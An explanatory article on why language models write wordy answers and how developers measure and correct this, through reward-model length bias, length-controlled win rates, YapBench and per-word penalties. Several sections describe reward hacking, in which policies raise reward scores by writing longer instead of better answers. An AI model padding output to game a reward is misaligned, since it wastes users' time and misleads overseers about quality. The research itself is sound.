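# Length penalties, length caps and information density in language model outputs

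## Why language models write more than they need to

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token, or unit of text, at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer requests. People often complain that these assistants write too much by restating the question, adding unnecessary caveats and closing with an offer of further help. Developers have several remedies. A length penalty reduces the training reward as a response gets longer. Length normalisation divides a response's score by the number of tokens it contains. A length cap sets a fixed limit on the length of a response.

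All these remedies act on a text's length, but what usually bothers readers is padding, meaning words that could be cut without losing anything the reader needs. A text with little padding has high information density, or much useful content per unit of text. Shortening a text raises its density only if it removes padding, and much of the argument over penalties and caps is about whether they remove padding or useful content.

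### How a model learns what to write

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. One of the possible tokens is an end marker, and the response stops when the model picks it. This procedure doesn't set a length in advance. Training makes responses longer or shorter by changing how likely the model is, at each point, to pick the end marker rather than start another sentence.

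A language model first learns to continue any passage plausibly by training on a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of requests and good answers. Next, the model writes its own responses, and developers update it using some signal about their quality. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy.

In preference training, that signal comes from comparisons. A person or another AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, forming a preference pair. Developers use many of these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, to score individual responses, so that the better response in each pair gets the higher score. The policy then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Another training term, the KL penalty, keeps the policy close to the model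 it started from, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text very unlike its training data. When the comparisons come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy to raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

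In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers can train a model without preference data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the plain form of this method, the reward depends only on the result, so a correct answer receives the same reward after ten lines of working as after ten pages.

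### From a rater's lean to a model's habit

If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55 times in 100, a reward model trained on their choices learns to give longer answers a slightly higher score, because length helps predict those choices and is easier to detect than good content. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards anything that raises the score, and adding a paragraph raises it more reliably than improving an idea does. A preference that only settled ties among the raters therefore pushes every response in training to be longer, until the KL penalty or a limit on output holds it back.

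In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary reward model on preference data from the AI company Anthropic and used it to score 4,000 responses from a fine-tuned model. The scores correlated strongly with length. This alone is weak evidence of a fault, since longer answers may also be fuller. Their explanation is that annotators tend to prefer longer text, so length goes along with quality in the training data and the reward model can reward length instead. In one of their examples, a user who has just had the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine" explained asks for a sentence that uses it. The fine-tuned model gives one sentence. After training against the ordinary reward model, it gives two, the first of which mostly explains the proverb again.

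Preference training can teach models to write longer answers, and the effect can be large. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singhal and colleagues (2024) reproduced most of the apparent gain from preference training in chat with a reward for length alone. Training without a reward model, as DPO does, doesn't remove the bias, because the preference pairs already favour longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites observations that DPO can also lengthen responses, and findings that GPT-4, as a judge, favours longer answers of comparable quality. Replacing human raters with an AI system may therefore carry the same bias into the data.

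Raters' preferences probably do not fully explain why models are wordy. Borisov and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that wordiness goes along with signs of uncertainty in the model and that verbose answers are often less accurate. A preference for fuller answers is also not always a mistake, since the longer answer may be easier to follow. Manning's *Style and information*, a book chapter on preference training, uses "chattiness" for growing length together with heavy formatting, emojis and bulleted lists, but it defends style as valuable and "intertwined with what the information is".

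### The answer and the working

The longest outputs are long for a different reason, which is that reasoning models write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. The user may see the trace, a summary of it or nothing. Because the model computes each token from the tokens before it, a written intermediate result is available to every later step. Without that written result, the model has to reach the answer with less computation. Words in a trace, unlike a cheerful opening sentence in a reply, can therefore help the model reach the answer even if nobody reads them.

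Some of the evidence that longer reasoning traces improve performance is circumstantial. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, starting at about the time that reasoning models appeared. New training methods arrived together with the traces, so timing cannot separate their effects. The gain from each extra token also shrinks until benchmark scores level off, as MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* shows by plotting scores against tokens used.

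Reasoning traces also contain unnecessary text. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* tested a range of models on questions that need no reasoning, such as the capital of Australia or the number of days in February in a leap year. All the models answered correctly, but the reasoning models generated hundreds of tokens, on average, before answering.

Leavitt and colleagues come closest to directly comparing ordinary verbosity with reasoning. They work for DatologyAI, a company that sells training-data curation, and they tested small models that answer questions about images on eight groups of tasks. Their own concise model wrote about 30 tokens per response. A wordier model without reasoning wrote about 60 and did better in none of the eight groups. A reasoning model did better than the concise one, by enough to justify its extra tokens under their criteria, in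 four groups at a size of two billion parameters and in one group at four billion. They conclude from the first comparison that ordinary verbosity doesn't improve accuracy, but the comparison can't establish this, because the wordier model was also trained on different data, which may explain its lower scores. Their finding that reasoning sometimes justifies its length deserves more weight, because the paper argues for brevity.

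A developer who counts all output tokens together is combining the reply with the model's working, though the two have different uses. A penalty on the total can shorten either or both, but a reader can judge only what was cut from the reply.

### How fast outputs have grown, and who pays

The research institute Epoch AI reported in 2025 that model responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. According to Leavitt and colleagues, Epoch's analysis found that mean output grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without reasoning and about fivefold for reasoning models, which wrote roughly eight times as many tokens as the others. These are averages over test questions, many of them hard, so they do not show how long ordinary chat replies have become. Leavitt and colleagues also cite a rise of about 330-fold in Google's monthly token volume over two years, but that count reflects more queries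 as well as longer outputs.

The number of tokens needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog's summary of Epoch's work, reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of a set of mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with 5 million. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cites this as a reason to doubt that long outputs will stay expensive. Leavitt and colleagues respond that cheaper tokens encourage longer reasoning and more queries, so total spending can still rise.

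Anyone who runs or rents a model pays for its output at every use, usually by the token. Leavitt and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed model size and accuracy, halving the output roughly halves both the cost and the waiting time. It saves more than half on long outputs, because part of the computation grows with the square of the length. A reasoning model that averaged 1,284 tokens used 35 times as much computation per correct answer as their concise model, with an accuracy of 70.4% against 69.1%. Much of that gap comes from the reasoning trace, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of padding in replies. The energy wasted is trivial for one reply and matters only at scale. Borisov and colleagues compare tens of wasted tokens to running an LED bulb for a few seconds.

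Long answers take readers' time and attention. Borisov and colleagues collected 304 prompts that need only a very short answer and ran them through 76 models. The typical excess length differed between models by an order of magnitude, which suggests that the questions alone do not explain the extra text. Borisov and colleagues also cite evidence that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and more complex explanations for complex ones, so the burden on readers comes from length that the question does not require.

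A longer text also gives its reader more errors to catch, though the number of errors doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to length. Leavitt and colleagues compared image captions from two models that differed only in training data. The concise model's captions were 59% shorter and contained 19% fewer false mentions (1.98 per caption against 2.45). They had fewer errors because they contained less text, and per character they had about twice as many false mentions.

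### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Three facts are useful: what to put in, how long to leave it after boiling, and what to do afterwards. Here are four invented answers.

| | Answer | Words | Useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Great question! Limescale is something that many people run into, and the good news is that you can deal with it easily at home. To get started, fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water. Next, bring the mixture to the boil, and then leave it to stand for an hour so that it has time to work. Once that is done, empty the kettle, boil some fresh water in it and throw that water away. And there you have it: a clean kettle! I hope this helps! | 90 | 3 |
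| B | Fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water. Bring it to the boil, then leave it for an hour. Empty it, boil fresh water and throw that away. | 30 | 3 |
| C | Limescale is a very common problem, and luckily it is easy to deal with at home. White vinegar mixed with an equal amount of water works well. Enjoy your tea! | 30 | 1 |
| D | Wht vin, H2O 1:1, fill; boil; std 1 hr; empty; reboil w/ fresh H2O; bin. | 15 | 3 |

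A word count correctly ranks B above A. But it also ranks B level with C, which doesn't tell the reader what to do after filling the kettle with vinegar, and it ranks D above B, although most people would much rather read B.

Real models differ in the way A and B do. In the caption tests by Leavitt and colleagues, one model averaged 5,229 characters and 18 factual claims per caption, while another averaged 752 characters and 13.3 claims. The first wrote about seven times as much text for about a third more claims, although some of its text was reasoning. Borisov and colleagues address the problem with B and C by comparing every response with a minimal sufficient answer to the same prompt, since length alone doesn't distinguish necessary content from excess.

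Comparisons like these support the argument that length remedies treat a symptom. On this view, the underlying fault is a reward that favors padding or fails to give credit for content. A length term depends only on the length of the answer, so it penalizes B and C equally, and strengthening it only increases the advantage of D. If training still produces B, something other than the length term must have made the difference.

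That claim still needs testing, because developers rarely train on length alone. They normally combine the length penalty with a reward for quality. If that reward registers missing facts, C loses to B on quality and A loses to B on length, so a simple penalty on words is enough to favour B over both. But if the quality reward comes from a reward model that has learned to score length instead of content, the developer is relying on that model's biased scores to correct its bias. D is harder to deal with because it contains all three facts, so it loses to B only if some part of the reward reflects the effort of reading it.

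## How to measure padding in a response

A developer who adds a length penalty needs to know what the model has stopped writing, but comparing word counts before and after shows only that it writes less. Better measures compare each response with another model's response, a minimal answer written by a person, or a compressed copy of the response itself. Other measures, described as information density, divide the number of keywords or claims by the response's length, but some of these in effect measure only length.

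### Win rates with length taken out

On the AlpacaEval benchmark, a tested model and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. A judge model gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how strongly length affects the win rate, using GPT-4 Turbo as the tested model, baseline and judge. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when it was prompted to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise but keep all the necessary information.

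Their correction is a logistic regression, which they fit to the judge's choices. It gives the probability that the tested model wins on one instruction as

P(win) = logistic( M + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + I )

Here M is the difference in overall quality between the two models, and I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is the length of the tested response minus the length of the baseline response, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the weight of length in the judge's choices. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues remove the length term and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. This gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the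 judge would prefer the tested model if both models wrote at the same length.

Suppose two models are equally good, so that M and I are zero, and that φ is 1. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its chance of winning is 68%, and at two standard deviations it is 72%. Without the length term, it is 50% in both cases.

The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement is weaker (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. Several open models with preference training fell eight places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's length bias.

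A length-controlled win rate summarizes a model's results over a set of instructions, so it can't identify individual padded responses. It also can't separate padding from content. If longer answers win because they contain facts that the shorter ones lack, the regression may attribute some of those wins to length and adjust for them.

A length-controlled win rate can also give short answers too much credit, which is the more dangerous error for someone testing a length penalty. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a plain version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before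 it attributes them to length. This lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A model that has learned to drop useful content could have its score inflated in the same way, so a developer should report the raw rate too.

One simpler correction averages the win rate separately over cases where the tested response is longer and cases where it is shorter, but the truncation trick raised that score by 40.8 points. Another divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. It resisted the trick better than the regression did but was more sensitive to prompts for longer or shorter answers. The regression is more general, because a developer can add a term for any feature that might sway a judge, such as the presence of lists. All these results come from models of 2024 or earlier and one set of fairly simple English instructions.

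### Information mass and what entropy counts

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges prefer longer answers because these usually contain more information, whereas Dubois and colleagues treat length as a distortion. Hu and Song's group assume that the quality a judge perceives rises with the sum of desirability and "information mass". Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts a response, and it depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency, not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure as conditional entropy.

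Hu and colleagues calculate a text's von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum mechanics that measures how evenly a matrix spreads its weight over independent directions. The matrix comes from the vectors that represent the text's tokens. Repeating a passage adds no new direction, but changing the subject normally does. Von Neumann entropy is different from what entropy usually means in work on language models, which is the model's uncertainty about its next token.

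Hu and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They first repeated each GPT-4 answer three times, which tripled the length and left the entropy unchanged. With GPT-4 as the judge, the repeated answers' win rate against the originals fell below 50%, so GPT-4 did not prefer length as such. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller judge, did favour the repeated answers, so a cheaper judge may reward repetition. They then asked GPT-4 for concise answers with only the most crucial points and for detailed answers that covered everything relevant. The concise answers had the lowest entropy and won 16.0% of comparisons with ordinary answers, while the detailed answers had the highest entropy and won 65.8%. Human raters gave similar results, with win rates of 10.8% for the concise answers and 61.6% for the detailed ones.

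Entropy therefore correlates with judges' preferences, but it doesn't measure relevance. In another condition, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to fill its answers with trivia, unrelated details and tangential anecdotes. They kept the entropy close to that of ordinary answers, but the win rate dropped far below 50%. They attribute the drop to lower desirability, so the judge still has to detect irrelevance. Entropy can help a developer find repetition, but comparing sentences is simpler.

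Dividing the entropy by the word count doesn't produce a useful density either, because the result mostly reflects the word count. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same instructions at several lengths. Between the shortest set, averaging 146 words, and the longest, averaging 913, the entropy rose by about 26% and the entropy per word fell by 80%. It would have fallen by 84% if the entropy had not changed at all.

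The more practical part of their work is AdapAlpaca, which needs no entropy. GPT-4 wrote reference answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in five bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. The judge then compares each tested response with a reference from the same band. On length-matched answers, the judge's win rates came close to those from 25 human raters:

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Judge, length-matched | Humans, length-matched | Length-controlled win rate | Humans, unmatched |
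|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 28.4% | 29.6% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| Detailed | 55.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 57.8% | 58.9% | 49.4% | 66.7% |

Hu and colleagues compare the two right-hand columns, find a 24-point gap for the concise answers and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the human votes in the last column include people's own reactions to length, which the length-controlled rate is meant to exclude. The human votes on length-matched answers are a fairer standard, and the length-controlled rate differs from them by 2 to 10 points. That is worse than AdapAlpaca, but not nearly as bad as Hu and colleagues describe.

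AdapAlpaca is well suited to comparing a model before and after training. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, before and after DPO, which lengthened its answers from 184 to 267 words. DPO raised the model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained after length matching. However, AdapAlpaca's length bands are 200 words wide, so it controls length least where answers are short. In the lowest band, a 30-word reply is compared with a reference that is typically nearly five times as long.

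### Excess over a minimal answer

YapBench, the set of short-answer prompts that Borisov and colleagues ran through 76 models, does without a judge. Each prompt comes with a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. With L as the length of the response and B as the length of the baseline, both in characters, the score is

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

One way to measure padding is to count the characters in a response and subtract the length of a baseline, the shortest answer that is sufficient. Counting characters makes models comparable even when they divide text into tokens differently. Subtracting the baseline avoids penalizing a model for necessary explanation. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the baseline is the single character "0". The reply "0°C" scores 2, and a 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit value, the atmospheric pressure and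 a note about impurities scores 146.

YapBench contains 126 short factual questions, 118 coding tasks that need one line and 60 inputs that are too unclear to answer, such as a lone "42", for which the baseline is a brief acknowledgement or request for clarification. Borisov and colleagues take a model's median score on each kind of prompt and average the three medians to get its YapIndex. These are some of their results, in excess characters, for models from 2025 or earlier:

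| Model | YapIndex | Unclear inputs | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427.0 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model, wrote the least excess text of all 76. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21), so brevity seems to depend on each developer's training choices. The kind of prompt matters as much as the model. GPT-5 was the most concise model on factual questions but wrote over 270 excess characters on unclear inputs, where it could have asked what the user meant. Small differences in rank mean little, since GPT-4's index of 51.2,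 for example, has a margin of about 21 either way. Borisov and colleagues add newer models to a live leaderboard.

YapScore excludes reasoning traces wherever the provider reports them separately. Turning reasoning on barely changed the length of GPT-5.2's visible replies, but it halved DeepSeek V3.2's index, from 426 to 215, and tripled Qwen-Plus's, from 267 to 800. A developer therefore can't predict how wordy a model's replies will be from whether reasoning is on.

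The benchmark does not check correctness, because Borisov and colleagues chose questions that nearly any assistant can answer. A wrong answer scores zero, the best possible score, if it is no longer than the baseline. The extra text can also be wrong. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury, then added that Pluto is larger than Mercury, although it gave diameters of 2,377 km for Pluto and 4,879 km for Mercury. YapScore counts the characters in that false sentence just as it would in a true one.

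Comparing a response with a minimal answer works only where people agree on what that answer is. A schoolchild and a historian who ask why the Roman Republic fell need different answers, so any baseline would make an arbitrary assumption about how much the reader already knows. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. They plan to add tasks that do need detail as a control, so that the benchmark doesn't reward a model for being too brief.

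### Compressing the answer and counting its claims

ConCISE, a measure from Ghafari and colleagues (2025), replaces the human baseline with the response itself. As Borisov and colleagues describe it, a helper model produces shorter versions of an answer by rewriting it, extracting parts of it and pruning words. A judge model checks that these versions keep the meaning and the named entities. The more the answer can be shortened without losing either, the more redundant it is. This works for questions that have no agreed minimal answer, but it takes several extra model calls per response, and the result depends on the helper model and its prompts. It also takes the original answer as the standard for what to preserve, so it treats an irrelevant anecdote as content to keep and doesn't detect missing facts.

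The verbosity compensation score, from Zhang and colleagues (2025), measures how often a model uses more words than necessary even when told to be concise. Borisov and colleagues cite a frequency of about 50% for GPT-4 on some tasks. The score is useful for checking whether a model follows a request for brevity, but it doesn't measure how much padding each answer contains. A length penalty could therefore halve the excess text without changing the score.

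Counting claims comes closer to measuring information density. A person or a model splits a response into separate factual statements and divides their number by the response's length in tokens or characters. In the caption tests by Leavitt and colleagues, the wordy model made 3.4 claims per 1,000 characters and the concise one made 17.7. The method needs a rule for what counts as one claim, since one person may find two claims in a sentence where another finds one. It also needs a check on truth, because false claims would otherwise raise the density.

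Even true claims can be padding. Borisov and colleagues quote a reply from Gemini 3 Flash to the bare prompt "42". The reply lists the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, Jackie Robinson's shirt number and the code for an asterisk. It has many claims per token, but the user asked for none of them. To detect padding, a count must include only the claims that the question calls for, so someone has to decide what those are, as YapBench does for its easier prompts.

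### Densities that reduce to length

Some published scores avoid that decision by counting keywords or matching words. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models the same questions in English and Norwegian and defined information density as

density = keywords / words × 100

A statistical method extracted up to 30 keywords from each response, and density was the number of keywords per 100 words. Nearly every response reached the limit of 30, so density depended almost entirely on word count. A 150-word answer with 30 keywords scores 20 and a 300-word answer with 30 keywords scores 10, whatever the extra 150 words contain. The rank correlation between density and length was about −1.0.

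Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure a length proxy, although they still refer to "greater lexical efficiency" in their highlights. Their results also depend heavily on the unit. For English prompts, Norwegian answers were 52% shorter than English ones in words but only 25% shorter in tokens, because the tokeniser splits Norwegian words into more pieces. The difference in density would have been much smaller if measured per token.

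OrderProbe, a benchmark by Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, uses the same name for a different quantity. Models have to restore scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and explain what they mean. The score for an explanation is

information density = brevity penalty × ROUGE precision

ROUGE precision is the share of an explanation's wording that also occurs in a reference explanation. The brevity penalty lowers the score of explanations that are longer than the reference without adding enough meaning, but Kang and colleagues give no formula for it. Extra words that aren't in the reference already reduce precision, so length can count against an explanation twice. A correct paraphrase also scores lower because its wording differs from the reference. When Kang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason first, it restored more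 expressions (41.6% against 30.5%), but its information density fell from 0.54 to 0.25.

A training reward called InfoDensity uses entropy in another way, so a developer can't tell from the name alone what a density score measures. A simple way to test a score is to add a useful paragraph to some responses and a filler paragraph to others. If the score falls by the same amount in both cases, it is measuring length.

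### The four kettle answers

The invented answers about limescale (A padded, B short and complete, C missing two facts, D abbreviated) show how these measures disagree. In this table, B is the minimal answer. The last column gives the share of each answer's words that also occur in B, matching each word of B at most once.

| | Characters | Excess over B | Needed facts | Needed facts per 100 words | Words shared with B |
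|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 457 | 303 | 3 of 3 | 3.3 | 33% |
| B | 154 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 10 | 100% |
| C | 158 | 4 | 1 of 3 | 3.3 | 30% |
| D | 72 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 20 | 27% |

C scores almost perfectly on excess length. A and C score the same on facts per 100 words, although a reader could clean a kettle by following A but not C. Word overlap ranks B first only because B is compared with itself, and it gives the other three nearly the same score although their faults are quite different. Using the number of needed facts together with excess length separates A, B and C, but still gives D the same score as B.

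The other measures add little here. AdapAlpaca would put all four answers in its lowest length band. ConCISE would probably shorten A and C a good deal, and B and D hardly at all. A length-controlled win rate needs a judge's choices over many instructions, so it doesn't apply to a single question.

### Which measures to combine

For short factual answers, a developer can check correctness first and calculate YapScore only on the correct ones, so that a wrong or incomplete reply doesn't score zero. The developer should report results separately for each kind of prompt, since an average would hide differences between them. GPT-5, for example, is terse on facts and wordy on unclear inputs. The test set should also include some questions that need a paragraph. If a length penalty shortens those answers as much as the others, it is probably removing content.

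Long explanations have no agreed minimal answer, but people can often agree on a list of points that a good one must include. They should write the list before they see any outputs, so that the outputs don't influence it. The developer then reports how many points each response covers and how many words it uses per point. If the word count falls and coverage holds, the model has cut padding or phrased things more tightly, but if coverage falls too, it has lost content. Measuring the similarity between old and new answers is a weaker check, partly because the scores can miss sentences that a token cap has cut off. Comparing responses with references of similar length, in bands much narrower than 200 words, can show changes in quality that the list doesn't cover. A few readers should also try to use the shorter explanations, because none of the automatic counts penalises text like D.

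In a reasoning trace, padding is working that the model could leave out and still reach the right answer. The basic measure is accuracy alongside the number of tokens in the trace, with the reply counted separately. For some problems, the minimum trace length is known. Borisov and colleagues describe a test by Chiang and Lee (2024) called GSM8K-Zero, in which the question already contains the answer, so no calculation is necessary. Models with preference training still wrote long calculations, which often introduced errors. A penalty that shortens traces on such questions removes padding. On hard problems nobody knows the minimum, so the developer has to experiment, for instance by deleting a step from many traces and letting the model continue from what remains. If accuracy drops, the step helped the model reach the right answer, even if it looked like repetition to a person.

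## Correcting a reward model that favours long answers

When a reward model scores long answers too highly, a developer can retrain it, adjust its scores or subtract a length penalty. How much any of these helps depends on how much of the reward came from length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the longer outputs produced by preference training to the reward model. Researchers had already noticed the increase in length, but had mostly treated it as a side effect of the training algorithm.

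### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, compared by people. Stack has answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both replies and was instructed to make one of them worse. For each set, they trained a reward model and then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train a policy. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

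The rewards rose as well. To separate better answers from longer ones, they grouped the responses from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards only within each group. The rise within groups made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer responses. Stack's starting answers were already close to the length limit, which probably explains part of its higher share. The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable, because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

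They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the words:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

This reward is highest when the response has the target length. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model and the average length of its responses in tokens. A panel of language models that simulates human raters judged the responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
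|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The learned reward models did only about as well as the length-only reward. But the judges can't have been rewarding length alone, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave even longer answers, which did much worse. Training on length without a KL penalty also did worse on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetition, so the policy could reach the target length only by writing more descriptive text.

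### Which of the early remedies worked

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" tested four changes to the reinforcement learning stage, with limited success: tripling the KL penalty, discarding long outputs, rescaling the rewards and subtracting a length penalty. Every run that trained successfully still produced longer outputs than the starting model and earned less reward than ordinary PPO. Rescaling worked best on WebGPT, where it cut the average output from 230 tokens to 128 and roughly tied with ordinary PPO, but on RLCD it won only 41% of comparisons. With the length penalty, the reward failed to rise on WebGPT and Stack. The failure on WebGPT is less surprising because nearly all of the available gain there came from length, so the penalty left little else to learn.

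Changing the preference data had larger but inconsistent effects. Length balancing means dropping pairs until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. The best result in the study came from balancing on Stack, where responses averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data agreed with the raters on only 52.6% of test pairs, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation between reward and length, from 0.67 to 0.62.

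The bias can survive balancing because length is easy to learn. Raters preferred the longer response in only 56% to 63% of pairs, yet the rewards correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training and found that the reward models' confidence stayed low on most of them. The pairs the models ranked correctly with high confidence were mostly ones in which raters preferred the longer response, and their high-confidence mistakes were mostly on pairs in which raters preferred the shorter one.

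### The bias in newer reward models

Later work has found the same problem in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's average response on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the rewards kept the average at 1,178 while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so a large gain didn't require doubling the length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls exploiting style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better.

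Some reward models favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared scores for concise and verbose versions of correct answers and found a length bias in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones penalised them. Subtracting a length penalty from the newer models' scores would make their bias worse. Developers can run the same comparison with little effort to check a model's bias before choosing a correction.

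### Charging a price per word

The simplest correction leaves the reward model alone and subtracts an amount proportional to length:

adjusted reward = R − α × L

R is the reward model's score, L is the length and α is the penalty per token or word. Singhal and colleagues set α to σ/N, where σ is a running average of the spread of the rewards and N is the length of the longest response they wanted. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length keeps changing during training, so they treated α as a constant to tune.

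The table applies the penalty to invented reward model scores for the four answers about limescale. Before the penalty, A (padded) scores 2.0, B (short and complete) 1.6, C (two facts missing) 1.1 and D (abbreviated) 0.9.

| Price per word | A (90 words) | B (30 words) | C (30 words) | D (15 words) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.90 | A |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | B |
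| 0.05 | −2.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.15 | D |

B scores highest when the length penalty is between about 0.007 and 0.047 per word. Below that range the padded answer scores highest, and above it the abbreviated one does. B scores exactly 0.5 more than C at every penalty. If the reward model had not marked C down for its missing facts and had scored it 1.7, no penalty would have made B score highest.

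Differences in reward can also be converted into win rates, which helps in choosing the penalty per word. In the usual model of preferences, the logistic function turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first. With a penalty of 0.01 per word, an extra 100 words must add 1 to the reward to offset the penalty, which is enough to win 73% of comparisons with the shorter version. With a penalty of 0.05, they would have to win more than 99%, and few useful paragraphs improve a response that much. These percentages apply only if the developer doesn't rescale the rewards before training.

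### The best defence of a length penalty

A length penalty can discourage padding without removing useful content, because the quality term in the reward distinguishes between the two. This is the best reply to the argument that length penalties treat a symptom. Suppose a response maximises quality minus α times length. Cutting a passage of n tokens would reduce the penalty by αn, so the cut must also lower quality by at least αn, or the shorter response would score higher. A long answer to a hard question can therefore still score best if each part adds enough quality, so the penalty encourages density, meaning quality per token.

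This works well if the quality score is accurate. A's 60 extra words give the reader nothing, so an accurate score would rate A no higher than B, and even a tiny length penalty would be enough to select B. The invented reward model needs a penalty of 0.007 per word only because it overrates A by 0.4. The penalty needed to remove padding is a rough measure of how biased the reward model is.

A worse reward model needs a larger length penalty, which also applies to useful words. If the model scored A at 4.5, A would win with a penalty of up to about 0.048, D would win with any larger penalty, and B would never win. The symptom argument is therefore strong when the quality score is poor, but weak when the score already falls when content is missing and overrates padding only slightly.

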